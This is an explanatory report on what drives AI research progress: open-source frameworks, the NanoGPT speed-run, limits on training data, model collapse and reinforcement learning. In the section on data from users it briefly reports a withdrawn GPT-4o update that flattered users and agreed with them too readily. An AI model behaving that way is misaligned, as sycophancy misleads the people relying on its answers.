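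Before frameworks, researchers derived these formulas by hand, coded them, and repeated both steps whenever they changed the network's design. An algebra mistake often produced a network that ran but learned badly. With a framework, the researcher writes only the forward calculation.

Torch, an early framework, appeared in 2002, according to *The history and future prospects of open data and open source software* (2021). It was based on Lua, a language few scientists knew. Theano, from the University of Montreal, followed around 2008. Researchers described a calculation in Python, and Theano worked out the derivatives and produced GPU code. Caffe, which Yangqing Jia wrote in 2013 as a PhD student at Berkeley, was fast and came with trained image-recognition networks that anyone could download, but users had to write the derivative of any new kind of layer by hand.

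Google released TensorFlow in November 2015. It worked much like Theano and could spread a calculation over many machines. In both, researchers described the whole calculation before running it, so an error could appear far from the line that caused it. PyTorch, which Facebook released in early 2017, recorded the operations as the program ran, so researchers could print a value halfway through or use an ordinary Python loop. Many switched to it, and Google later gave TensorFlow a similar mode. *Machine Learning in Python* (2020) reports that most recent machine-learning libraries were based on Python. Sharing a language made it easier for one group to use another's code.

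Because of open-source software, researchers now need to write little code themselves. *nanoGPT*, a free program by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, defines a language model in one file of about 300 lines and trains it with another of similar length. It reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2 in about four days on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs.

Researchers saved the most work when they stopped deriving formulas by hand, a gain that can't be repeated. PyTorch was more convenient than Theano, but switching from Theano to PyTorch surely saved less work than switching from pencil and paper to Theano.

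### Faster code that everyone can use

Frameworks also spread improvements in low-level code, the instructions for moving and multiplying numbers on the chip. In a transformer, an operation called attention compares every token (a word or part of a word) with every other. A text of 8,000 tokens requires 64 million comparisons, each producing a score. A straightforward program writes all the scores to the GPU's large memory, reads them back to convert them into weights, writes the weights to memory, and reads those back to calculate a weighted average, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory, as the first TPU did.

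FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues released in 2022, works on blocks small enough to stay in the fast memory beside the arithmetic circuits. It keeps a running average and a running total of the weights, so it can make the weights add up to one without having every score at the start. Suppose the first block has a total weight of 4 and an average of 10, and the second has a total weight of 6 and an average of 20. The combined average is (4 × 10 + 6 × 20) / 10 = 16, and the program can then discard both blocks. The answer is exact apart from rounding. Dao and colleagues reported that GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast as with a popular open implementation, and 1.7 times as fast as with a version that Nvidia's engineers had optimised.

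Very few researchers can write such code. After PyTorch's developers included it in 2023, everyone else could get the extra speed by calling a standard function. They later added FlexAttention, which lets a researcher describe an unusual pattern of attention in a few lines of Python and turns the description into fast code. This partly addresses Sara Hooker's worry that good ideas fail because they run slowly on existing chips, but it helps only with ideas that resemble attention, which excludes the capsule networks she discusses.

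### Studies of adoption and value

Nobody seems to have timed researchers with and without a framework. The best-known studies of open-source software measure other things.

Max Langenkamp and Daniel Yue addressed the question most directly in *How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI* (2022). They interviewed AI researchers and developers, and analysed contributions to GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They argued that open-source software creates value by standardising tools, increasing experimentation in AI research and supporting commercial products, and estimated that each dollar invested corresponds to at least $100 of economic value. The interviews make the effect on experimentation plausible but don't measure it, and the dollar figure covers the whole economy, not just AI research.

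In *Engineering value*, Rock (2022) used the release of TensorFlow as a natural experiment, since Google alone chose the date. He used over 180 million job records and 52 million skill records from LinkedIn to identify which companies employed people with AI skills. TensorFlow made deep learning much easier to learn, so those skills became more plentiful. Companies whose engineers already had more of them gained 4–7% in market value, and the middle fifth of companies gained most. Rock attributes the gains to other things these companies own that make the skills useful, such as accumulated knowledge, which become more valuable when engineers are easier to find.

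The result shows that investors thought the release mattered. But share prices reflect expected profits, and a company can profit from deep learning without discovering anything. General enthusiasm for AI in the same months would also have raised the share prices of companies with AI skills, though Rock's results held up under alternative specifications.

In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimate the value of all kinds of open-source software. According to the figures Willison (2025) quotes on his programming blog, the most widely used software would cost $4.15 billion to write once but is worth $8.8 trillion to the companies that use it. Without it, those companies would need to spend 3.5 times as much on software. The $8.8 trillion figure is very uncertain, and *The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024),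 a summary of the paper, gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion.

AI accounts for only a small part of this. According to Heise's *Harvard study*, code in Python, the main language of AI research, made up $55 million of the cost of writing all the code once, compared with $803 million for Go, a language common in web services. The paper explains that free software can matter so much because a company that uses existing code saves the whole cost of writing it, however many others use it. These savings don't measure how much sooner a researcher gets a result.

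### Donoho's argument

Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, made a much larger claim for sharing. A statistician at Stanford, he argued that machine learning advanced so fast because its researchers had adopted three practices at once:

- They share data, so that everyone can work on the same examples.
- They share code in a form that others can run again exactly, with the same software and settings.
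- They compete in open challenges, each with a public dataset, an agreed score and a public ranking (a leaderboard).

When all three are in place, a researcher who hears of a new result can rerun it within minutes, change something and see whether the score improves. If it does, she publishes the new code and others build on it. Donoho calls this frictionless reproducibility. He believes that without it, the previous decade's progress would have taken longer than a decade, because far fewer people would have contributed and nobody would have known which results to trust.

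He supports the argument by considering what happens when each practice is missing. Without a challenge, people explore data but have no agreed problem to solve. Without shared data, as in much clinical research, they can't compare their results. Without shared code, they can see who won but can't build on the winning method. His example of this last case is the Netflix Prize, in which teams competed for $1 million to predict how customers would rate films.

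The benefit of shared code is the easiest to believe, because fields without it lose a lot of time. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a large check of published research in psychology and cognitive science in which 38% of the code was unusable and only 31% of the analyses gave the published result. A researcher who wants to build on such work has to spend weeks repairing it or start again.

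Challenges help ideas spread. In the 2012 ImageNet contest for image recognition, a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. The test was well known in the field, so the result was hard to dismiss as the product of a dataset chosen to favour the method. Most groups soon switched to neural networks. But a leaderboard can also mislead. Donoho himself notes that when entries are very close, a set of random tweaks can win by luck.

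It is less clear whether fast progress needs all three. Researchers who predict the shapes of proteins have had shared data and a regular contest, CASP, since 1994. The biggest advances came in 2018 and 2020 with Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, and the company didn't release the 2020 system's code until 2021. Sharing helped AlphaFold's designers, who relied heavily on public data and published ideas, but they won by a wide margin with code their competitors couldn't see.

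Money and computing power are the other obvious explanation. Donoho estimates that the world's computing capacity had grown perhaps 10,000-fold since smartphones began to spread. He argues that other methods could have taken deep learning's place if they had received the same billions of dollars and thousands of recruits. If so, the money must have mattered a great deal. His comparison of fields can't separate the effect of sharing from that of investment, because machine learning had the most sharing and, by the end of the period, some of the largest investments.

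### The NanoGPT speed-run

The NanoGPT speed-run, a public contest, comes close to a controlled test because the hardware stays the same while people share everything else. Contestants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs until its loss on unseen web text falls to 3.28, roughly the level of the smallest GPT-2, and the shortest time wins. *Modded-NanoGPT*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of the contest's own page, lists the rules. Contestants may change almost anything except the stream of training data. They have to submit enough runs to show that they didn't reach the target by luck, and they publish their code, which the next person can improve.

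| Date | Record | Speed-up since the start |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | 1× |
| October 2024 | 12 min | 3.8× |
| November 2024 | 5 min | 9× |
| January 2025 | 3 min | 15× |
| about October 2025 | 2 min 20 s | 19× |
| March 2026 | 1 min 26 s | 31× |
| June 2026 | 1 min 17 s | 35× |

The last entry is less certain than the others. It comes from a post on X by Wang (2026), who credits an AI system built by the company Recursive with lowering the record from 79.7 to 77.3 seconds.

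Better hardware would have made much less difference over a similar period. According to a note in another copy of the contest's page, held by Ecosyste.ms, the starting program took 90 minutes on eight A100s and 45 minutes on eight H100s. One new generation of GPU therefore doubled the speed, while changes to the code multiplied it by about 35. Most of these changes reduced the number of calculations. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that training time fell roughly in line with that number, and that using the chips more efficiently played a fairly minor role.

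People often combine gains from software and hardware. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019 and that he could beat its score for about $73 in early 2026, a 600-fold reduction. Karpathy took many of his latest improvements from the speed-run, but the reduction also reflects newer chips and different rental prices.

The starting program was also some way behind the best published methods. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined the 77 records up to March 2026 and sorted them by the origin of the main idea. Ideas taken directly from a paper or software library made training 6.7 times as fast. Ideas the contestants adapted contributed a further factor of 3.0, and ideas they invented contributed a factor of 1.6. Multiplied together, these factors account for the whole speedup of about 31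 times. On a logarithmic scale, ideas taken directly account for more than half of the improvement, and invented ideas for about a seventh.

The NanoGPT speedrun is strong evidence that shared software speeds up research, at least on this problem. Upgrading PyTorch alone cut the record time from 13.1 minutes to 12.0. Adopting the newly released FlexAttention cut it from 7.2 minutes to 5.0, and METR describes that contribution as essentially a switch to the new library. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* estimates that a later version of FlashAttention saved about three more seconds.

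In July 2026 METR (2026) also estimated how much work the contest had taken. Its researchers interviewed two leading contestants, used a language model to estimate the hours behind every record, and raised those estimates to match what the contestants remembered. They estimated that the 33-fold speed-up achieved by April 2026 had taken about 1,650 hours, less than one person's working year. Original ideas took roughly eight times as many hours per 1% gain as copied ones.

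The true total is certainly higher. One of the two contestants reported around 500 further hours of thinking and chatting about ideas over the year, and the estimate leaves out the work of the people who wrote the papers and libraries. Sharing that work is so useful because someone has to do it once, and everyone who copies it afterwards needs only a small part of the time.

Copying works best while there is a backlog of ideas to copy. In the first eight months, the contest's record time fell by a factor of 15. Over the next 17 months it fell by a further factor of 2.3, and a third of the later ideas were original. Once a group has caught up with the published literature, sharing can bring it new ideas only as fast as other people produce them. Even so, progress after the slowdown was steadier than one might expect. From January 2025, each 1% improvement took about 16 hours, and that figure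 did not clearly rise while the speed roughly doubled. METR's researchers doubt that such steady returns would last over a wider range.

Donoho's explanation depends on large numbers of contributors, and the evidence for that is mixed. By April 2026 the contest had 38 contributors, but ten of them produced 90% of the speed-up. An open contest may still be the best way to find those ten, since nobody had to hire them or know who they were. METR interviewed two of them. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," and each had spent only $3,000–4,000 on computing.

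That remark may not apply to large laboratories, where testing one idea can be expensive. Some of the tricks also work only on small models. When the organisers scaled the October 2024 version up to 1.5 billion parameters, training cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. That is a 2.5-fold reduction, though the same code had made training the small model more than three times as fast.

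The contest's most important invention is Muon, an optimiser, which is the rule that turns derivatives into changes to a model's parameters. A few directions tend to dominate each update, so Muon rescales it to give all directions similar weight. According to the contest's page, this let the small model learn as much from about a third less data, while adding less than 2% to the running time. Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, developed Muon after another researcher, Jeremy Bernstein, sent him a draft of a theoretical paper. The Chinese companies behind Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two much larger open-weight models, later adopted it.

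### Do better models bring more open tools?

Muon went through a complete feedback loop. Volunteers used free tools to find a better training method, and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, used it to train a large model and released the model to the public. Moonshot also published its improvements to Muon, so other researchers could start from a better version.

Large companies have also paid for many of the tools. Google built TensorFlow and Facebook built PyTorch mainly for their own staff, and they could afford so many engineers partly because AI had become valuable to them. Giving the software away cost them little, since they earned their money from advertising. In return, outsiders fixed bugs and new recruits already knew the tools. Rock's explanation of market values suggests another motive, because companies with plenty of data and computers gain when more people learn to use them.

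This motive is weaker when a company sells the model itself. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 in 2023 left out the size of the network, the training data and the training method, citing competition and safety. As models become more profitable, companies have more reason to keep their methods secret, so success in research can reduce sharing. The exchange is also one-sided, since OpenAI's researchers can read everything about Muon without showing the speed-run's contestants their own unpublished results.

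Leading models kept improving after their makers became more secretive, which counts against the strongest form of Donoho's claim. He could reply that a laboratory with hundreds of researchers has its own shared code, data and tests, so the same process continues inside the company. That may well be true, but each laboratory then has to repeat work others already did.

Researchers who download an open-weight model can study its parameters or train it further without paying for the original training run. They usually can't repeat that run, because the company has kept the data and often the training code, so an open-weight release falls well short of what Donoho describes.

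The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by a fairly short time. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it estimated an average lag of about three months. Both figures compare the performance of released models, not how quickly ideas become public. The developer of an open-weight model may have caught up by rediscovering a closed laboratory's method, buying more chips, or training on the closed model's answers. Laboratories also use their newest models internally before releasing them, so outsiders can be further behind than these figures suggest.

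The sites where researchers share their work also depend on large companies. Papers with Code listed research papers beside their code and kept thousands of leaderboards, so it came closest to combining Donoho's three practices in one place. Meta, Facebook's parent company, owned the site and closed it in July 2025. The code stayed on GitHub and the papers stayed online, so the main effect is that researchers now have to do more work to find the best published result on a given test.

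Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and datasets, has taken over part of that role. It is also a company, and in 2023 it raised money from investors including Nvidia, Google and AMD, which all design AI chips. Nvidia has good reason to support the site because it sells more chips when more people train and run models, but it has less reason to help those models run well on chips from Google or AMD. Hugging Face also maintains Transformers, a free library through which many researchers first try a new model, and changes to it could make switching to a rival's chips easier or harder.

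## Growth in training data and its limits

AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest, learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs. They came from ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues first published in 2009. The team searched the web for pictures of thousands of kinds of object and paid people online to check that each picture showed the right one. The full collection grew to about 14 million pictures, and few research groups could have afforded to build it themselves.

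ImageNet gave those groups enough pictures to train large networks. With only a small set of pictures, a network with 60 million parameters tends to memorise them instead of learning what a dog looks like. ImageNet also gave the groups a common test that stayed the same for years. Using results from that test, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* compared about a hundred computer-vision models. The paper found that better algorithms contributed as much as doubling compute every nine months.

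Benchmarks become less useful over time, though. By 2017 the best entry's error rate was below 3%, and the organisers ended the contest. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new set of test pictures by the same method, and the models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it. Their ranking hardly changed, so the original test was still a reasonable guide to which of two methods was better.

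Labels made ImageNet expensive, but language models can be trained without them. The model predicts the next token from the ones before it, and the training program checks the prediction against the token that actually followed, so almost any web page can be used. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) list free text collections ranging from C4, with 160 billion tokens, to FineWeb, which came about five years later and has 15 trillion. They also released their own pool of 240 trillion unfiltered tokens.

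### What a doubling of the data buys

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured how much additional text helps in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. Researchers call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model the team built with it:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

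N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The loss is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. No model can get a loss below 1.69, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

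| Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 70 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.083 | 0.134 | 1.908 |
| 70 billion | 5.6 trillion | 0.083 | 0.111 | 1.884 |
| 140 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.066 | 0.163 | 1.919 |

Doubling the data lowers the loss by 0.029, which raises the typical probability of the correct token from about 14.4% to 14.8%. The next doubling needs twice as much new text and lowers the loss by only 0.024. The formula's constants are also uncertain. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024, using data points they recovered from the paper's charts. With their constants, the first doubling would lower the loss by about 0.017.

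Small changes in loss can still make a large difference to test scores. Li and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 140 billion tokens, and it scored 38% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. It scored 51% when trained on twice as many tokens. To gain another 13 points, they needed more than nine times as much data as in the second run, with extra code and mathematics mixed in.

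Having too few parameters and having too little training data each add to a language model's error, so enlarging the model without enlarging the dataset is wasteful. Hoffmann's team recommended about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a developer with 100 times the compute should use a model ten times as large and ten times as much text. As chips supplied more compute, developers therefore needed much more data.

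### When public text may run out

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared this demand with the supply. In the 2024 version of their paper, they found that the training sets of notable language models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2010. They estimated the supply in four steps:

1. Google's index contains about 250 billion web pages.
2. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about 4 bytes. That gives over 400 trillion tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in each figure, the median is 510 trillion and the range is 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.
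3. After removing duplicates, developers can use only 10–40% of web text without making the model much worse.
4. A model can profitably read the same text several times, which is worth up to five times as much data.

The last two adjustments roughly cancel out, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest known training set in 2024, used for Meta's Llama 3, had 15 trillion. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, they will go from 15 trillion tokens to 400 trillion in a little under four years. The full calculation gives a median date of 2028 and a range of 2026 to 2032. That date comes about a year earlier if developers train smaller models on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, which many do because smaller models are cheaper to run.

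The 2022 version was more pessimistic, predicting that high-quality text such as books and scientific papers would run out before 2026. Other researchers then found that models trained on well-filtered web pages could outperform those trained on such curated sources, and that repeating text a few times did little harm. Demand for training data has so far followed the projection. Alibaba reported training Qwen3, released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, almost exactly 2.4 times Llama 3's total a year earlier, although other models had generated some of that text.

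Demand for training text is growing so fast that doubling the supply would delay the date it runs out by less than ten months. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that using every social-media post and private message would add only a year and a half. Doing so would also violate people's privacy. Paying people to write wouldn't help much either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day could produce about 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

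### Permission and price

Much of this text belongs to people who may not want AI companies to use it. A website can post a file called robots.txt that asks particular crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to stay away. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) checked about 14,000 websites whose text appears in three public training sets, using archived copies of each site dating back to 2016. In mid-2023, sites holding about 1% of the tokens in these sets completely barred at least one major AI developer or web archive. By April 2024 the figure was 5–7%, and among the largest sites it had risen from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. The increase began just after OpenAI and Google published the names sites could use to block their AI crawlers.

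Terms of service were stricter, restricting 45% of the tokens in C4. If developers lost that share of all web text, Villalobos's date would come only about eight months earlier. But some kinds of site refuse more often than others. News sites barred crawlers from nearly 45% of their tokens, and a model without them would know less about recent events. Most crawlers ignore terms of service, and robots.txt has no legal force of its own, so developers who respect these restrictions lose the most data. Longpre and colleagues worry about academic researchers in particular.

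American courts have issued mixed rulings on training AI with copyrighted books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case in Meta's favour, but warned that other authors might win by showing that AI-written text hurt their sales. Neither decision binds other judges. In the European Union, rights holders can opt out of commercial text mining with a machine-readable notice. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data.

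Companies can also buy permission to use data. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) cites Google's $60 million deal with the discussion site Reddit, which had signed $203 million of such contracts by early 2024. These prices are small compared with the largest laboratories' computing bills, but a university group could not afford them. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) describes laboratories turning to proprietary sources as they exhaust public ones.

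### How much progress came from better data

Developers have also learned to choose their text better. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge says he thinks this explains most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress (Beren, 2025). He compares Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. The two have almost the same design, but Qwen3 performs far better, and he credits its training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks that people test. Llama 2's data was mostly random web pages, while Qwen3's included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam questions. He admits that he offers no detailed evidence, and he proposes testing the idea by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

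In DataComp-LM, Li and colleagues kept the model design and training method fixed and changed only the data. After training on 280 billion tokens, the model scored 51% on MMLU with their collection, compared with 37% with FineWeb-Edu, a respected filtered collection. With half as many tokens, their model still scored slightly higher than the FineWeb-Edu model, so switching to the better data helped more than doubling the compute.

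Most of the improvement came from one simple program, trained to recognise text resembling either a set of instructions with answers or popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. The team kept the 10% of pages that scored highest. People's judgements of quality were a poor guide. Adding Wikipedia, books and other sources considered high quality improved weaker collections but made this one slightly worse.

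*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, comes closer to the full experiment. It combined public model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At the largest scale tested, newer data made training 12 times as efficient and newer designs 3.7 times. That supports Beren's claim for small models. However, its figure for both together works out at about 15-fold over the six years, while multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so the gains seem to overlap or the estimates are rough.

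The models used millions of times less compute than GPT-4, and careful data selection could matter less at larger scale, because a larger model has more capacity to spare for bad text. Small runs could also understate the value of design changes, many of which served to stop very large training runs from breaking down. The results also depend on the choice of test, since some data scores better only because it is closer to the test questions. The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents and legal opinions, did worse than an older set of web pages, probably because the test questions didn't cover those subjects.

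Part of this dispute is about terminology. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts better data as "algorithmic progress" but acknowledges that the name is a bit misleading. Research produced the gain under either name, because someone had to invent the filter. But the distinction matters for judging how long the gain can last. Nearly all these datasets are selected from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and once the best pages are in the training set, a better filter has fewer good pages left to add.

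Shared data has also reduced the compute this kind of research needs. The smallest test in DataComp-LM takes 26 hours on one H100, while a test with a 7-billion-parameter model takes 3,700. The smallest test ranked ten ways of choosing data much as the 7-billion-parameter test did, with a correlation of 0.84, and a 740-hour test raised the correlation to 0.98. A researcher can therefore discard most bad ideas using less than 1% of the compute of a full trial.

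### Data from users

AI research would have a data feedback loop if its results led to more data. *AI and the Economy* (2026) gives the usual account, in which users generate data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more users. It doesn't measure any of these steps.

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has measured one such feedback loop. Its software suggests the next few lines of a program, and the company repeatedly retrains the model based on whether programmers accept the suggestions. In September 2025 it reported that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. This loop works well because the user's decision is quick, frequent and closely related to what the company wants to improve.

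Conversations are harder to learn from, partly because people often like answers that are wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Contracts with business customers also usually keep their data out of training by default, so the developer can't learn from much of the most valuable work.

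### Models that learn from their own text

Models can also write training data, and in large quantities. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models alone were producing 100 billion words a day. At that rate, a year's output would be close to their estimate of all the high-quality text in Common Crawl.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a model, used it to generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Models trained this way can lose rare information. If one document in a thousand mentions a rare disease, a generated dataset may omit the disease, and the next model can't learn about it from that data.

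1. The first model learns this frequency correctly and writes 1,000 documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease.
2. If none does, the second model never learns that the disease exists, and no later model can recover it.
3. If a few do, the next model has the same chance of error, starting from whatever frequency it saw. After five rounds, the disease has vanished in about 73% of cases.
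4. Common topics fill the space, so each dataset is more uniform than the one before.

Models also make mistakes of their own, and later models trained on their output learn those mistakes as facts. Shumailov's team prompted its models with a passage about medieval church towers, and by the ninth generation the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Researchers call this degradation model collapse.

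Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that old data can be kept. They trained small language models on simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the models got steadily worse, and by the eighth round one was writing non-words such as "possibilitant". The loss stayed level or fell when they added the new stories to the old ones.

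A simplified mathematical version explains the difference. When new data replaces the old, each generation adds one unit of error, so ten generations add ten units. When new data is added to the old, the data from generation i is only 1/i of the total and adds 1/i² units. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65 however many generations follow. The original data has to be kept, because models trained on a growing dataset of purely artificial text still got worse, only more slowly. Even when the data was kept, the error of image models rose a little, and the faces they generated lost details such as glasses.

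Later papers disagree about how reassuring this is, partly because researchers define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count collapse as avoided if the error stays within a limit. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a model has collapsed if larger datasets no longer improve it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites their result that collapse, in this sense, persists even with real data in the mix. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating artificial data can leave a model worse than one trained on the real data alone. Several papers therefore recommend limiting the share of artificial data or adding fresh real data in each round.

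The stricter definition applies to a feedback loop, because artificial data has to improve the next model, not just avoid harming it. It can do this by presenting real information in a more useful way. In 2025, Moonshot AI compared two methods for its Kimi K2 model. Training on the same encyclopedia text ten times gave a score of 24% on a test of factual questions, while training once on each of ten reworded versions gave 29%. Rewording adds no facts, so its benefit is limited, but it lets developers get more out of scarce text.

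### Tasks that a program can check

Artificial data is much more valuable when something outside the model can check its quality. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a calculation or a piece of code with tests. The model might make 16 attempts and succeed twice. Training then makes the two successful attempts more likely and the other 14 less likely, so the model may succeed five times in the next 16. The model wrote every attempt, but the checker added information the model didn't have about which ones were right.

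In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained an existing language model by reinforcement learning alone, without any worked examples of reasoning. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* attributes many of the gains in AI over the past two years to reinforcement learning.

This method needs a model that sometimes succeeds, because 16 failures give it nothing to reinforce. Better models can therefore learn from harder problems, which makes this the most convincing of the data loops. However, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found that with hundreds of attempts per problem, the original models solved at least as many problems as the trained ones, which suggests that training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Nvidia researchers reported new abilities in some areas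 after training for longer. Greater reliability would be useful even without new abilities, since users rarely want to read hundreds of answers.

Laboratories also need problems to train models on. According to Beren, they pay doctors and people with PhDs to write questions and example answers, and commission copies of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb for models to practise on. He puts the yearly revenue of two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at about $1 billion each. He slightly lengthened his estimate of how long human-level AI would take because so much handmade material is needed. The blogger willdepue, in *A Stargate for Data*, calls the internet a one-time subsidy to AI and expects progress in each field to depend on how well developers cover it with new data. Models can write some of the tasks, especially in programming, but a program that checks a legal strategy or a theory of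 history is much harder to write.

### The data loop in economics

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which either people or machines can do each task. Doing a task produces data, and machines get better at the task as that data accumulates. For example, a company that drafts insurance letters with AI would collect the corrected letters, train the AI on them, and then use it for more of its letters.

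How far automation goes depends on how easily the output of one task can replace that of another (σ) and how strongly more data raises a machine's productivity (η). If σ is no greater than 1/η, machines eventually take over all the tasks. When η is 0.5, for example, this limit is 2. If σ is above the limit, the economy can keep concentrating on tasks that already have plenty of data, and the rest may never be automated. If data from one task also helps with related tasks, and a chain of such links connects all the tasks, full automation follows whatever the values of σ and η.

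Automation can start quickly, but it always slows down if the stock of machines is fixed. The share of tasks left to people then falls as a power of time. For example, it might fall from 40% in year 10 to 20% in year 20 and 10% in year 40. If the owners instead reinvest their income in more machines, growth accelerates without limit, even with steep diminishing returns to data.

That last result assumes that data never loses its value, which is doubtful for data about a changing world. In the model, data is also created automatically, whereas a real company has to record its work, get permission to use it and decide whether to share it with an AI developer. The model shows what can happen in principle, but it doesn't estimate how strong the loop is today. Cunningham and colleagues' own model includes the same loop, from capabilities to output to data and back, but they found hardly any estimates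 of how much laboratories spend on data. One of the few public clues is that Beren's two suppliers each earn about $1 billion, which doesn't show how much the data improved the models.

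## PhD students and researchers moving into data science and AI companies

The doctors and PhDs who write practice questions for AI laboratories are late arrivals in a movement that began before 2012, when highly trained people started leaving universities for companies with a lot of data. Writers in the 2010s took this as a sign that AI research would speed up, but they ran together three kinds of move:

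- Physicists, astronomers, neuroscientists and others became data scientists.
- New PhDs in computer science took jobs in companies instead of universities.
- Researchers in other parts of computing, such as databases or graphics, switched to machine learning.

A physicist who leaves physics to predict which customers will cancel their phone contracts adds nothing to AI research. A new machine-learning PhD who joins Google was probably going to do AI research anyway, so her choice affects what she works on and how many chips she can use, but not the number of AI researchers. A database expert who switches to machine learning adds to that number, as does the occasional physicist who joins an AI laboratory.

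### Physicists become data scientists

Jonathan Goldman joined LinkedIn in 2006 with a physics PhD from Stanford. He built a feature that suggests people a user may know, which brought the site millions of extra page views. Thomas Davenport and DJ Patil told his story in the *Harvard Business Review* in October 2012, in an article that called data scientist the sexiest job of the 21st century. In 2011 the consultancy McKinsey forecast that by 2018 the United States would be short of 140,000 to 190,000 people with deep analytical skills.

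Goldman's feature was useful, but nobody learned from it how to build a better learning algorithm. The same was true of much of the work that later recruits did, such as forecasting sales or testing which version of a web page sold more.

VanderPlas (2013) wrote *The big data brain drain* while he was a postdoc (a researcher on a short contract after the PhD) in astronomy and computer science at the University of Washington. His central claim, reported by eCampus News (2013), was that the skills a successful scientist needs were becoming hard to tell apart from those companies wanted. Universities rewarded papers and gave little credit for software, so the people who were best with data had the most reason to leave.

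VanderPlas was worried about science rather than AI. In a passage reprinted by insideHPC (2013), he discussed a telescope that would produce 30 terabytes of data a night for ten years. He expected the project to need several dozen astronomers who were good with data, and doubted that enough would apply at academic salaries. The telescope, now part of the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, released its first images in June 2025, so any staff shortage did not stop the project.

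Researchers also left academia for reasons other than pay. A scientist quoted in Scientific American's *Are “Big Data” Sucking Scientific Talent into Big Business?* complained that journals cared more about interesting results than true ones, and that professors seemed to spend most of their time on grant applications and email. Reporting Texas' *Science Doctorates Make a Beeline for Data Jobs* (2016) describes Yazan Al-Hasan, who spent six years on a neuroscience doctorate and three more as a postdoc before he gave up waiting for a permanent post.

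Conversion programmes made leaving academia easier. Insight Data Science, which the physicist Jake Klamka founded in 2012, ran free seven-week courses that prepared PhDs for data-science jobs. Universities tried to keep some of these researchers. In November 2013 the Moore and Sloan foundations gave three universities $37.8 million over five years, partly to create careers for scientists who write software. In *Hacking Academia*, VanderPlas (2014) reported that his earlier essay had led to many conversations and collaborations on the subject. But he later went to Google, where he works on JAX, a framework that many AI researchers use.

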